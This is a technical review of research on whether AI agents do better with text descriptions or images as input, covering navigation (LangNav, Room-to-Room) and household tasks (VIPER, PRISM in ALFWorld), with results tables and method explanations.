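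The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, so perception could not fail in simulation. The researchers also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using pretrained models to find and name the objects. After one demonstration of each task, Spot could bring a person a piece of fruit or throw away a drink, even with different objects on the table. Most failures came from captioning errors. The system found an object but could not describe it well, and GPT-4 cannot judge whether an object is relevant if its name is wrong.

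Rahman and Xue present their method as an alternative that does not need demonstrations. Peng and colleagues' system does need them, but only to train the policy. GPT-4 chose the features from the command alone, so an agent that learns from rewards could use the same kind of filter.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the FrozenLake experiment. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of VLM agents, found that adding captions to the pictures improved learning in FrozenLake, but its agents still received the pictures as input. *Reward-Zero* (2026) is closer in method. It has a VLM describe a robot's surroundings, turns the description into a text embedding, and uses the embedding to calculate a reward that grows as the description becomes more similar to a description of the goal. Instead of filtering detail out, it prompts the VLM for more, including the positions of objects and the state of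 the robot's gripper. Richer descriptions produce more distinctive embeddings, which make it easier to distinguish small steps towards the goal.

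## Indoor navigation from captions

FrozenLake has 16 squares drawn in one style, so it gives little idea of how well descriptions work in real rooms. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a harder test, Room-to-Room, which combines photographs of 90 real indoor scenes with 21,567 written instructions, such as one to leave the bedroom, go down the hall and wait by the stairs. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, and at each one it receives photographs of its surroundings and picks a direction. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. Some test routes run through scenes from the training set, while others run through unseen scenes and so test the agent out of distribution.

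*LangNav* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2023) gave its agent captions instead of photographs. The agent did much better than image-based agents when only a few real routes were available for training, but worse when there were thousands.

### Describing a room

BLIP, an image captioning model, writes a sentence about each direction the agent can walk in. An object detector can add a list of the objects in view. A template then joins these to the direction, as in this invented observation:

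> To your 30 degree left is "a hallway with a wooden floor". Details: door, potted plant.
>
> To your straight ahead is "a kitchen with a white table". Details: chair, oven.
>
> To your back is "a bedroom with a large bed". Details: bed.

The policy is LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It takes in the instruction, the earlier observations and choices, and the current observation, then outputs the caption of the view to walk towards, such as "a hallway with a wooden floor". The language model processes the words itself, so there is no filter or separate text embedding. The output does not include a direction, so if two views have the same caption, the output matches both.

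A sample route in the paper shows how rough the descriptions can be. The agent is instructed to go past a pizza oven, but the captions mention only an ordinary stove and oven. The detector lists a toilet in a view that BLIP captions as a staircase and a mirror. At the last step, the captions for three of the five views describe a bedroom with a bed and differ only in details such as a dresser. The prompt includes a warning that descriptions are sometimes incorrect. Pan and colleagues left the detector's object lists out of their main experiments because the lists made no significant difference.

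### Copying the expert

Pan and colleagues trained LangNav by behavioural cloning, without rewards. For each step t of an expert's route, let u be the instruction, hₜ the history, dₜ the current descriptions and aₜ the expert's choice. Training adjusts the policy π to increase

Σₜ log π(aₜ | u, hₜ, dₜ),

which makes the expert's choices more probable. The experiment still bears on the choice of input. A policy can only copy the expert in new buildings if its input contains what it needs to pick the right direction, and that is equally true of a policy that learns from rewards. But LangNav never had to discover a route by trial and error, so its results do not show whether captions make exploration easier.

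The expert's routes contain no wrong turns, so when training on the full dataset, Pan and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the steps in the demonstrations with random ones and recorded the correct way back. They left this out of the experiments with few routes, where it reduced performance.

### Ten thousand invented routes

Pan and colleagues began with ten real routes from a single scene, each with three instructions. They showed GPT-4 three instructions at a time and asked for ten more like them. For each new instruction, they gave GPT-4 an example of a real route with a similar instruction and asked it to write a route of five to seven steps, with captions for the views at each step. In one generated route, the agent goes through a door next to a potted plant, and at the next step both are behind the agent. Generating 10,000 routes cost about $500.

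The table gives percentage success rates in unseen scenes. RecBert and DuET are image-based agents, and DuET also builds a map as it moves.

| Agent | Input | 10 real routes | 100 real routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RecBert | images | 9 | 19 |
| DuET | images | 12 | 23 |
| LLaMA2-7B, real routes only | captions | 11 | 19 |
| LangNav (LLaMA2-7B, real and invented routes) | captions | 32 | 34 |

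Without the invented routes (third row), the same language model did no better on captions than DuET did on images. Adding them raised success by 21 points with ten real routes and by 15 points with a hundred. Text made this extra training material easy to produce, because GPT-4 could write the observations directly, whereas an image-based agent would have needed thousands of consistent pictures of houses that do not exist.

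RecBert and DuET had only the ten real routes, while the text-based agent also had information about houses from text generated by GPT-4. The gap between 32 and 12 per cent therefore does not compare text with images on equal terms. Image-based agents could use the same method if generating consistent images became as easy as generating text.

Success depended more on which model wrote the routes than on how many it wrote. With 2,000 routes from GPT-4, the success rate was 31.1 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent with 2,000 from the weaker GPT-3.5. Increasing the number of GPT-4 routes to 10,000 added only half a percentage point. Pan and colleagues suggest that the instructions were too alike, since all of them were based on ten real routes. Most started at one place, passed another and stopped at a third, and they stayed in living areas on one floor, whereas Room-to-Room instructions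 often involve stairs.

GPT-4 was much worse at following routes than at inventing them. When asked to navigate from the captions, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent with one worked example. This is probably partly because it could invent a building to fit a route but had to navigate one that already existed. Prompting also made a large difference. *NavGPT* (2023), which also gave text descriptions of the views to a GPT model with no navigation training, succeeded 34 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues point out that NavGPT also reasoned step by step and used true distances to leave out objects more than three metres away.

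### From rendered rooms to real ones

Text could also help an agent transfer what it learned in a simulator, because a rendered sofa and a photographed sofa can both become "a couch". That is a much bigger change in appearance than the new ice colours in FrozenLake. Pan and colleagues tested the idea with ALFRED, a set of household tasks in computer-generated rooms. They kept only the parts of each task that involve walking somewhere, and merged ALFRED's 25-centimetre steps in groups of four to bring them closer to the longer moves in Room-to-Room. They trained on ALFRED first, then on 0, 10 or 100 real routes, without any of GPT-4's invented ones. Success rates in unseen Room-to-Room scenes, in per cent, were:

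| Agent | Trained on ALFRED first? | 0 real routes | 10 real routes | 100 real routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RecBert (images) | no | – | 9 | 19 |
| RecBert (images) | yes | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| LangNav (captions and objects) | no | – | 11 | 17 |
| LangNav (captions and objects) | yes | 18 | 18 | 24 |

Training on ALFRED raised LangNav's score by seven points with either 10 or 100 real routes. It did not help RecBert with 10 routes and lowered its score by four points with 100, perhaps because RecBert had adapted to the look of the rendered rooms. With no real routes, LangNav succeeded 18 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for an agent that moves at random.

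LangNav and RecBert differed in more than their use of text or images. LangNav used a much larger pretrained language model, and its ALFRED descriptions included the simulator's object labels, which are always correct and which RecBert did not have. The transfer was also modest. LangNav reached 18 per cent when trained on ALFRED and ten real routes, compared with 32 per cent when routes invented by GPT-4 replaced ALFRED, though the second result used a newer version of LLaMA.

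### A smaller drop from a lower start

With the full training set, image-based agents came out ahead. Some of them learned with help from an oracle, a program that supplies the correct next move wherever the agent has wandered during training. The figures are again success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Input | Oracle? | Seen scenes | Unseen scenes | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangNav | captions | no | 55.0 | 43.2 | 11.8 |
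| LangNav, also trained on ALFRED | captions | no | 55.9 | 45.6 | 10.3 |
| ScaleVLN | images | no | 67.2 | 47.4 | 19.8 |
| HAMT | images | yes | 75.0 | 65.7 | 9.3 |
| ScaleVLN | images | yes | 76.9 | 72.9 | 4.0 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that LangNav overfits less to the scenes it trained in. Compared with ScaleVLN without an oracle, it was 12.2 points behind in seen scenes but only 4.2 points behind in unseen ones, so its performance dropped less than ScaleVLN's when the scenes changed.

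Both results can follow from captions leaving out detail, including some that an agent could wrongly rely on and some that it needs. Suppose a photograph shows green wallpaper and an unusual chair, and the caption mentions neither. In a familiar building, an image-based agent can learn to turn right at the green wallpaper. This fails in a new building, so the image-based agent loses some of its advantage there. But if an instruction mentions the chair, recognising it is useful in any building, and the caption agent cannot do it.

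The last two rows of the table show that image-based agents can also avoid a large drop. When ScaleVLN trained with an oracle, its drop shrank from 19.8 points to 4.0 and its score in unseen scenes rose by more than 25 points. The image-based agents in the table also trained on extra synthetic routes, so they differ from LangNav in more than their input.

Later results weaken the case for captions further. In *DV-VLN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a LLaMA-2 agent on BLIP captions and reached 54 per cent in seen scenes and 52 per cent in unseen ones, a drop of only two points. But they list ScaleVLN at 81 per cent in both, and DuET at 79 and 72 per cent. By then, an agent could cope with new buildings without giving up visual detail.

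The advantage of text with little data also disappears well before the full dataset is used. In *NavCoT* (2024), another LLaMA 2 agent that reads captions succeeded in 31 per cent of unseen cases after training on 3,000 real routes. HAMT, which was already pretrained on images and text, reached 57 per cent after training on the same number. LangNav reached only 43 per cent even with the full training set.

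Pan and colleagues also tried using captions alongside images rather than in place of them. They attached an embedding of each caption to RecBert's image features. The success rate rose slightly, from 19.0 to 19.3 per cent with 100 routes and from 47.1 to 48.8 per cent with the full training set.

### How much of the loss is in the captions?

A caption agent can fail because the description is poor or because the language model makes a bad choice from a good one. In LangNav, captions seem to account for many of the errors. When Pan and colleagues corrected the captions by hand on ten routes where the agent had made a mistake, the agent made the right decision on seven of them. *V-IRL* (2024) found a similar pattern outdoors, using street photographs. Strong language models navigated well when told which landmarks were in view, but success fell sharply when vision models had to find the landmarks.

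Better decisions also help, even with the same captions. DV-VLN has the language model propose several moves and then check each one. The model checks whether the move is correct, and whether a landmark hidden from the instruction can be inferred by assuming the agent makes that move. On a sample of 90 routes, this raised success from 39 to 52 per cent. LangNav instead uses the model's first answer.

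More detailed descriptions can make navigation worse. *NavCoT* tested three kinds of description, also on 90 routes. Captions with rough directions such as "turn left" led to 48 successes. Lists of detected objects with the same directions led to 24, perhaps because a list does not say how the objects are arranged. Captions with exact angles led to 16. *NavCoT* suggests that exact angles distract the model, since people rarely use them when giving directions. LangNav's template does include angles, so the effect may depend on the rest of the setup.

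Some details are hard to put in a caption unless the captioner knows why they matter. *RAVEN* (2026), a study of memory in navigation agents, gives the example of a refrigerator containing chicken thighs. A captioner might write "meat in a refrigerator", and an agent that searches its written notes for chicken thighs might then miss them. *RAVEN* stores image embeddings instead.

Prompting the captioner for specific details recovers part of this loss. *MemEye* (2026) tested agents on questions about images they had seen earlier, rather than on navigation. A stronger captioner, prompted for small text, exact colours and the identity of individual objects, produced captions two to three times as long. On questions about whole scenes or regions, the score of a text-based agent rose from 0.425 to 0.595, level with agents that kept the images. On questions about individual objects and fine detail,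 it rose from 0.235 to 0.387 but remained below the scores of agents that kept the images.

### The same agent with text or images

LangNav and its image-based rivals differ in much more than their input. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation with Analogical Textual Descriptions in LLMs*, came closer to a fair comparison. They used one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and prompted without any navigation training, and changed what it received. They tested it on 216 Room-to-Room instructions:

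| Input | Success, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| captions by BLIP-2, an older captioning model | 38.5 |
| captions by GPT-4o | 45.6 |
| images | 47.7 |
| descriptions that compare the views | 50.0 |
| images and comparing descriptions | 50.0 |

A better captioner removed most of the disadvantage of captions. The remaining gap between GPT-4o's captions and the images is about five instructions out of 216, and the gap between the images and the best descriptions is about the same size. Neither gap is large enough to show whether text or images work better.

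A captioner that processes one photograph at a time can write nearly the same sentence for several views, a form of aliasing that comparative descriptions address. In one example, GPT-4o described three views as the interior of an ornate chapel, which does not help an agent whose instruction mentions the benches. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o all the views together and asked how they differed, it identified a confessional booth in the first, benches in the second and the altar in the third. The agent then chose correctly. The prompt also included distances to the views, which the agent with images alone did not receive.

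Adding the images to these descriptions did not raise success but shortened the routes. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent could see less prominent objects instead of walking further to look for them. The task was hard for general-purpose models of that period with images too. In *VLN-MME*, Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025) gave GPT-5 the images without navigation training, and it succeeded on 38.5 per cent of their own Room-to-Room sample.

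### A grid instead of a caption

*SOL-Nav* (Peng, Ma and Ma, 2026) replaces free-form captions with descriptions closer to the Doom program's patches. It divides the camera image into a six-by-six grid. For each cell, a program writes the average distance, the object type that fills most of the cell and the main colour, such as "depth=2.1, semantic=door, color=white". The agent also receives coarser grids for 18 earlier frames. Peng, Ma and Ma trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights on expert routes to turn this text into the next four moves.

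The caption-based agent was tested on a harder version of Room-to-Room, in which it turns by 15 degrees or moves forward by 25 centimetres instead of jumping between viewpoints. It succeeded in 53.6 per cent of cases in unseen scenes. NaVILA, an image-based agent more than ten times its size, reached 49.7 per cent, or 54.0 per cent with extra training data. The best image-based agent with extra data reached 58.2 per cent. The object types in the captions can come from a vision model or from the dataset's own labels. If the benchmark runs used the labels, the agent achieved its score with perfect perception, as in Doom.

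Peng, Ma and Ma also removed one kind of information at a time:

| Description | Success, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| complete | 53.6 |
| without colour | 48.7 |
| four by four grid | 34.5 |
| without earlier frames | 26.5 |
| without distance | 21.6 |
| without object types | 20.3 |

Object types and distances mattered most, but ordinary captions rarely give distances. Colour added about five points, so a colour filter like the one in FrozenLake would have lowered this agent's performance.

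The grid leaves out shape and texture, which Peng, Ma and Ma acknowledge could matter in complex scenes. Their agent came within three metres of the goal at some point in 72.9 per cent of runs, more than any of the image-based agents they list, but often failed to stop there. A grid of object names may give the agent enough detail to follow a route but too little to recognise exactly where it ends. Another possible cause is how the agent learned when to stop, which the researchers plan to improve.

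## Household tasks with one model that describes and another that acts

LangNav only had to choose which way to walk, and it learned entirely by copying an expert. In *VIPER*, Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for household tasks in which the agent also has to pick up, clean and heat things. The VIPER agent first copied an expert and then improved through reinforcement learning. They also trained a similar agent directly on images, which allows a closer comparison between text and images than LangNav's.

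### The ALFWorld tasks

ALFWorld is a simulated home based on ALFRED, the set of tasks on which Pan and colleagues trained LangNav before moving it to real rooms. The agent receives a goal in words and has to carry it out with text commands such as "go to fridge 1". There are six kinds of task:

- Pick: put an object in a given place.
- Look: examine an object under a lamp.
- Clean, Heat and Cool: do this to an object, then put it in a given place.
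- Pick two: put two objects of the same kind in a given place.

The agent can use only some commands in each situation. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an agent standing at an open cabinet has about 50 permitted commands. Most are for going to a place, and the rest include taking each object in the cabinet. The out-of-distribution test has 134 tasks in layouts that do not occur in training.

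Along with an image, ALFWorld can supply a description that a program writes from the simulator's data. These descriptions include hidden objects, unlike the ones Schwartz and colleagues generated the same way for Doom, which left out anything a player could not see. *PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the VIPER study, gives an example in which the text lists four objects on a toilet but the image shows only a spray bottle. A roll of toilet paper is hidden behind the bottle, and a plunger and a cloth do not appear at all.

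### From an image to a command

VIPER gives ALFWorld's images, not its text, to Florence-2, a small, frozen vision-language model (VLM) with 220 million weights. The prompt is always "Describe in detail the image", which Aissi and colleagues chose by comparing the descriptions that several prompts produced. It does not mention the goal, and no filter edits the description.

The policy, the language model Mistral-7B, then receives the description, the goal and up to five past commands. The past commands matter because each image shows only part of the home. In one example, the goal is to put a candle in a cart, and the description lists a toilet seat, a flush tank, a dustbin, a brush and a wall. Only the past commands show that the agent has just picked up the candle and has already visited a cart.

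This is a successful run, with the descriptions shortened. The goal was to put a hot egg on the countertop.

| Step | Florence-2's description | Command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a sink, a tap, a bowl and an apple | go to garbagecan 1 |
| 2 | a counter with a kettle, eggs and vegetables | take egg 1 from garbagecan 1 |
| 3 | a counter with eggs, vegetables and a spoon | go to microwave 1 |
| 4 | a microwave with an egg in front of it | heat egg 1 with microwave 1 |
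| 5 | a microwave with an egg in front of it | go to countertop 2 |
| 6 | an egg on a counter next to a sink | put egg 1 on countertop 2 |

At step 2, Florence-2 described a kitchen counter, but the agent correctly took the egg from the garbage can. The agent could do this because the policy chooses from a list of commands instead of writing its own.

### Scoring the permitted commands

VIPER scores every permitted command using the probabilities that Mistral-7B gives to its tokens (words or pieces of words). If command a consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, and p is the prompt containing the goal, description and past commands, its score is

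score(a) = (1/n) · P(w₁ | p) · P(w₂ | p, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | p, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Dividing each score by the total over all permitted commands turns the scores into probabilities. The product tends to shrink as a command gets longer, and the factor 1/n lowers the scores of long commands further. The formula in *PRISM* does not include this factor.

Suppose that only "take egg 1" and "take apple 1" are permitted, and that each word is one token. The model gives "take" a probability of 0.5. After "take", it gives "egg" 0.2, "apple" 0.6 and "potato" 0.2, and after either permitted object it gives "1" a probability of 0.9. The scores are

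take egg 1: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) / 3 = 0.03

take apple 1: (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) / 3 = 0.09

so the agent takes the egg with probability 0.25 and the apple with probability 0.75. If the model wrote its own commands, it would begin one in ten with "take potato", although there is no potato to take. Scoring a fixed list rules out such mistakes, and training does not have to spend time on them.

The list of permitted commands can also reveal objects that the description omits. In the toilet example, ALFWorld's list includes taking the plunger and the cloth, which are not in the image. If VIPER scores the same list, its policy can take an object that Florence-2 failed to mention, because a command names it.

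### Copying first, then rewards

ALFWorld comes with a rule-based expert, and Aissi and colleagues used 3,382 of its successful runs for behavioural cloning. They then trained the policy with PPO for about 500,000 steps, which took roughly 200 hours on four graphics processors for each kind of task. In both stages they adjusted only a small set of weights added to Mistral-7B.

Without training, the system almost never succeeded. Cloning alone raised average success to 72 per cent, and PPO added three percentage points. Most of the gain from PPO came from Clean, which rose from 67 to 77 per cent, and Heat, which rose from 87 to 92. Pick, Look and Cool did not change.

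PPO without cloning reached about 70 per cent on Pick and Look but zero on the other four kinds of task. An untrained agent is unlikely to find an egg, take it, heat it and put it down in the right place by chance, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Switching from images to text did not solve this exploration problem.

### A large gap with many causes

Aissi and colleagues compare VIPER with RL4VLM, the agent that Zhai and colleagues trained, and with Reflexion, a language-model agent that receives ALFWorld's own text. These are their success rates:

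| Task | RL4VLM | VIPER | Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Look | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Heat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Cool | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Pick two | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

VIPER's average is more than three times RL4VLM's, but Aissi and colleagues give two likely reasons unrelated to describing images. RL4VLM writes out its reasoning before its command, so it can produce commands that are not permitted, and its prompt contains no past commands. Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped RL4VLM, since Zhai and colleagues found that success fell from 21.7 to 16.3 per cent without it.

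The training differed even more. RL4VLM first learned from about 1,000 runs by GPT-4V, which succeeded in 19 per cent of its attempts, whereas VIPER copied only successful runs. RL4VLM then trained with PPO for 5,000 steps, a hundredth of VIPER's total. A single RL4VLM agent had to learn all six kinds of task. Its scores are the highest points on its training curves.

Zhai and colleagues gave RL4VLM images along with a prompt that included ALFWorld's own text description and the list of permitted commands. Aissi and colleagues, however, list it among the agents that rely on images alone. RL4VLM did much worse than VIPER despite having better text, so its low score is not evidence that images are a poor input.

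The gap between VIPER and Reflexion is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from Florence-2's mistakes, but Reflexion's text includes objects that no image-based system could detect. EMMA, an agent that learned from a text-based expert but received only images during testing, averaged 0.82. Images therefore contain enough information for an agent trained this way to do better than VIPER.

### The same task with the image as input

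The most useful comparison is with a second agent, which Aissi and colleagues built from Idefics-2, a VLM with eight billion parameters. Its prompt had the same structure as Mistral-7B's, but with the image in place of the description. Both agents learned by behavioral cloning on the same expert runs, for the same number of iterations. Neither was trained with PPO, which would have taken too much computing time.

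| Task | Number of test tasks | Image | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Look | 18 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Clean | 31 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Heat | 23 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cool | 21 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Pick two | 17 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Average | 134 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The averages are the same, and the largest differences, on Look and Clean, are about three test tasks each. Given this result, nearly all of the 54-point gap to RL4VLM seems to come from better training and a better way of choosing commands.

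The follow-up study, *PRISM*, supports this. A newly trained Idefics-2 agent succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for Mistral-7B with descriptions. A second pair of models, from the Qwen3 family, succeeded 68 per cent of the time with images and 69 per cent with descriptions.

These tests could easily miss a modest difference. With 134 tasks and a success rate near 70 per cent, each average has a standard error of about four percentage points. Results also vary between training runs. Aissi and colleagues repeated PPO training three times on Look alone and found a standard error of three points.

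Still, replacing the image with a generic paragraph did not noticeably lower performance, even though it discarded most of the image's detail, a common worry about text. The descriptions also did not help the agent cope with unfamiliar layouts, a benefit people commonly hope to get from text.

This does not contradict the FrozenLake result, because the tests changed different things. Rahman and Xue changed the look of the ice and kept the task the same. ALFWorld's test rearranges the rooms and furniture but draws them in the same style, so there is little irrelevant visual variation for a description to remove. Nobody has tested VIPER and its image-based counterpart with new colours or textures, where text would be more likely to help.

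### A larger describer or a smaller policy

Aissi and colleagues also swapped the models inside VIPER, again with cloning alone:

| Describing model | Policy model | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florence-2 (0.2 billion weights) | Mistral-7B | 0.72 |
| Idefics-2 (8 billion) | Mistral-7B | 0.70 |
| Florence-2 (0.2 billion) | LLaMA-1B | 0.57 |

Using a describing model more than 30 times as large made no real difference, while using a smaller policy model lowered performance by 15 points. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the policy, which they call the reasoning module, matters more than perception, and they use this to justify training only the policy.

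The policy was also the only part they trained, so the second swap changed how well the system could learn. The first swap, between Florence-2 and Idefics-2, compared two frozen models with similar general prompts. A larger model helps little if the prompt does not lead it to mention the object the agent needs. The small difference between their results therefore does not show that the content of the descriptions is unimportant.

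### Asking for what the description left out

The follow-up study tested this by improving the descriptions without changing the models. In *PRISM*, Idefics-2 first describes the image as before. The language model then compares the description with the goal and writes questions, usually two or three, that begin "Do you see". Idefics-2 answers from the image, and the language model merges the answers into a new description. This step can add details, while the filter in FrozenLake could only remove or reword them.

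The descriptions had been limiting the agent's success. With cloning alone, the questions raised the success rate from 70 to 77 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 69 to 75 per cent with Qwen3. PPO raised the Mistral-7B version's rate to 80 per cent.

Aissi and colleagues also tried the simpler method of including the goal in the prompt for the first description, but this lowered the Qwen3 version's success rate from 69 to 64 per cent. The VLM sometimes described objects that were not there, apparently because they appeared in the goal. Asking about objects one at a time was more reliable. In a sample of 1,000 steps, 91 per cent of the objects that Idefics-2 reported were present, and it reported 93 per cent of the objects present.

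Attaching the questions and answers to the original description gave 72 per cent with Qwen3, compared with 75 per cent for the merged version. Questions that people wrote for these tasks gave 77 per cent, perhaps because the writers drew on their knowledge of ALFWorld. For a heating task, the human question was about a microwave, while the model's was about a stove or other heat source.

The method also helped in Room-to-Room, the navigation test from the previous section, where it succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a version of LangNav that Aissi and colleagues built from the same models. The gap is too large to be due to chance, given the 2,349 test routes.

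In ALFWorld, with the questions, the text agents scored seven or eight points higher than the agents that received images. But the image-based agents had to choose a command without first answering questions about the picture. The gain may come from looking for specific objects before acting, which an image-based agent could also learn to do.

### Tracing a command back to the image

Descriptions and images led to about the same success in the basic comparison, so the main argument for VIPER's design is that people can read the descriptions. Aissi and colleagues also use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output.

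Let F(x) be the model's score for the chosen command when its input is x, a long list of numbers. The method also needs a neutral input x′, such as all zeros. It moves gradually from x′ to x and adds up how strongly the score responds to each number along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The contributions of all the numbers add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the score. Measuring the response only at the final input can be misleading. Suppose the score is 2x until it reaches its maximum of 1, and x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1, a small change in x has no effect, so x would seem not to matter. Integrated gradients includes the first half of the path, where the score rises from 0 to 1, and correctly gives x a contribution of 1.

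VIPER uses the method twice. The first pass measures how much each word of the description contributed to the command. The model represents each word by a vector, so VIPER adds up the contributions of the vector's numbers to get the word's total. The second pass takes an important word, such as "egg", and finds which pixels led Florence-2 to write it. This produces a heat map, which a standard image-processing technique turns into outlines of objects.

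In one example, the goal is to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. Florence-2 described a sink with a tap and three cups, and the agent picked up a cup. The first pass highlighted the words "sink" and "cups", and the second located the sink and three cups in the image. The program takes the number of regions to outline from the description, so the number of cups is not an independent check. When Aissi and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the image-based agent, they got a noisy map and a box around the whole picture.

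### The apple and the egg

In another example, the agent had to heat an egg and put it on the countertop, but it took an apple from a dining table. Florence-2 mentioned a table with several items on it, "including an apple and other objects". The egg was one of those "other objects". Aissi and colleagues conclude that the error began with perception.

Florence-2's description left out the egg on the table, and reading the description was enough to find the omission. Integrated gradients can only highlight words that are present, such as "apple". Mistral-7B had no access to the image, so it could not have learned about the egg from Florence-2. With an image-based agent, the egg is always somewhere in the input, so we cannot tell from the input alone whether the agent recognized it.

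But the omission may not fully explain the command. Nothing in the description suggested that the apple was an egg, and a good policy would have kept searching. Aissi and colleagues make the same point about a run in which Florence-2 missed a potato and the agent heated a tomato instead. They blame perception for missing the potato and the policy for not looking further. ALFWorld's list of permitted commands should also have included taking the egg, since it was on the same table. If so, the policy scored taking the apple above taking the egg, even though the egg command named the object in its goal.

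The image-based agent also took the apple, even though its input included the egg. This mistake can therefore happen even when no description has left out the egg.

A third run shows how much these diagnoses depend on judgement. The agent had to put a box on a dresser. Florence-2 described a box on a sofa, and the agent went to the sofa. Aissi and colleagues call this purely a reasoning error because the agent knew about the box. But an agent in ALFWorld normally has to go to a piece of furniture before it can take something from it, so going to the sofa seems a sensible first move. The agent later took a box, but at step 50 it was still trying to reach the dresser. None of the six descriptions shown from this run mentions a dresser, so poor perception may have been at fault.

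Aissi and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and did not count how many of VIPER's failures began with a bad description. Adding the egg to the description and rerunning the policy would show whether the omission caused the wrong command. Pan and colleagues ran this kind of test when they corrected LangNav's captions by hand.

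## Vision-language agents that are given captions or write their own

VIPER used one model to describe the image and another to choose the command, and trained only the second with rewards. A single VLM can do both jobs. It receives the image, writes text that ends in an action, and learns from rewards which text leads to success. Because the same weights produce both the description and the action, training can change what the description mentions.

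Text can reach such a policy in two ways. Something outside the agent can supply a caption c beside the image o:

a ~ π(· | o, c)

Or the agent can write its own description d before it acts:

d ~ π(· | o), then a ~ π(· | o, d)

Either way, the agent keeps the image, so it can still tell apart two situations with the same text description. The drawback is that a new background still changes the policy's input.

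### Captions beside the image

The FrozenLake result from *Gym-V* was one of four comparisons between an agent that received only images and one that also received captions. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning with its image encoder frozen. Two of the tasks each consist of a single question about a picture. In largest_island, the agent must find the area of the largest connected patch of land on a grid. In longest_path, it must find the highest-scoring route through a network of numbered arrows without visiting any point twice. The other two tasks are games, FrozenLake and Minesweeper.

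Captions improved learning in all four tasks. The largest effect was on longest_path, where the agent with images alone made little progress, while the agent with captions quickly came close to the best possible reward. In the two games, captions made learning faster and raised the final reward. The results are shown as training reward curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of the smaller gains is hard to judge.

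The researchers conclude that captions and game rules determine "whether learning succeeds at all", but this was true only for some tasks. The agent needed captions to learn longest_path but could learn the other three tasks without them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it hardly improved unless the prompt explained the rules. In Minesweeper, it earned more reward without the rules.

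### Who wrote the captions?

The captions probably came from the simulator, though the researchers do not name the source. They add text through a software wrapper around each task, give "state summaries" as an example of what it can add, and mention no captioning model. In the published code, each *Gym-V* observation has a text field next to its image.

The result on longest_path also suggests that the captions came from the simulator. The agent needs the right arrows and numbers almost every time to earn nearly the maximum reward, and VLMs often failed to get these from the picture. Of nine models that the researchers tested without training, the best was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.5 per cent on this family of network problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 13.5 per cent. Some of those failures were reasoning errors, but captions written by such models would probably have contained many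 mistakes.

If the simulator did write the captions, they gave the agent a perfect reading of the picture, as the program did in Doom. The gain then measures how much the agent loses by misreading pictures. It does not show that captions from another VLM would help, because that VLM would also have to read the picture. It also does not show that the agent benefited from having text and image together, because a caption that lists every arrow and number makes the picture unnecessary, and the comparison did not include an agent with captions alone.

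### Rewarding an accurate description

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, had the agent write its own text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family, with PPO. Its tasks included Sokoban, FrozenLake without slipping, finding objects in a simulated home, and moving things with a simulated robot arm. They varied what the agent had to write before its action, and gave it a small reward for keeping to the required format. These are the success rates:

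| Text before the action | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Finding objects | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| any reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| current state, reasoning | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| reasoning, predicted next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| current state, reasoning, predicted next state | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| the same, with rewards for accuracy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

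Writing something before acting helped a great deal in three of the four tasks. Requiring a description of the current state added much less. Compared with free reasoning, it made no real difference in Sokoban or FrozenLake, helped in finding objects, and left the robot arm unable to do anything. Free reasoning can already include a description when useful, which may explain why requiring one helped so little. Only combining a description with a prediction beat free reasoning on all four tasks.

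For the last row, Wang and colleagues also rewarded the agent for being right about the world. At each turn t, the agent writes a description dₜ of the current state and a prediction pₜ of the next one. The reward for this text is

0.5 · m(dₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 · m(pₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the true states and m is a matching score between 0 and 1. Success in the task itself earns a separate and much larger reward.

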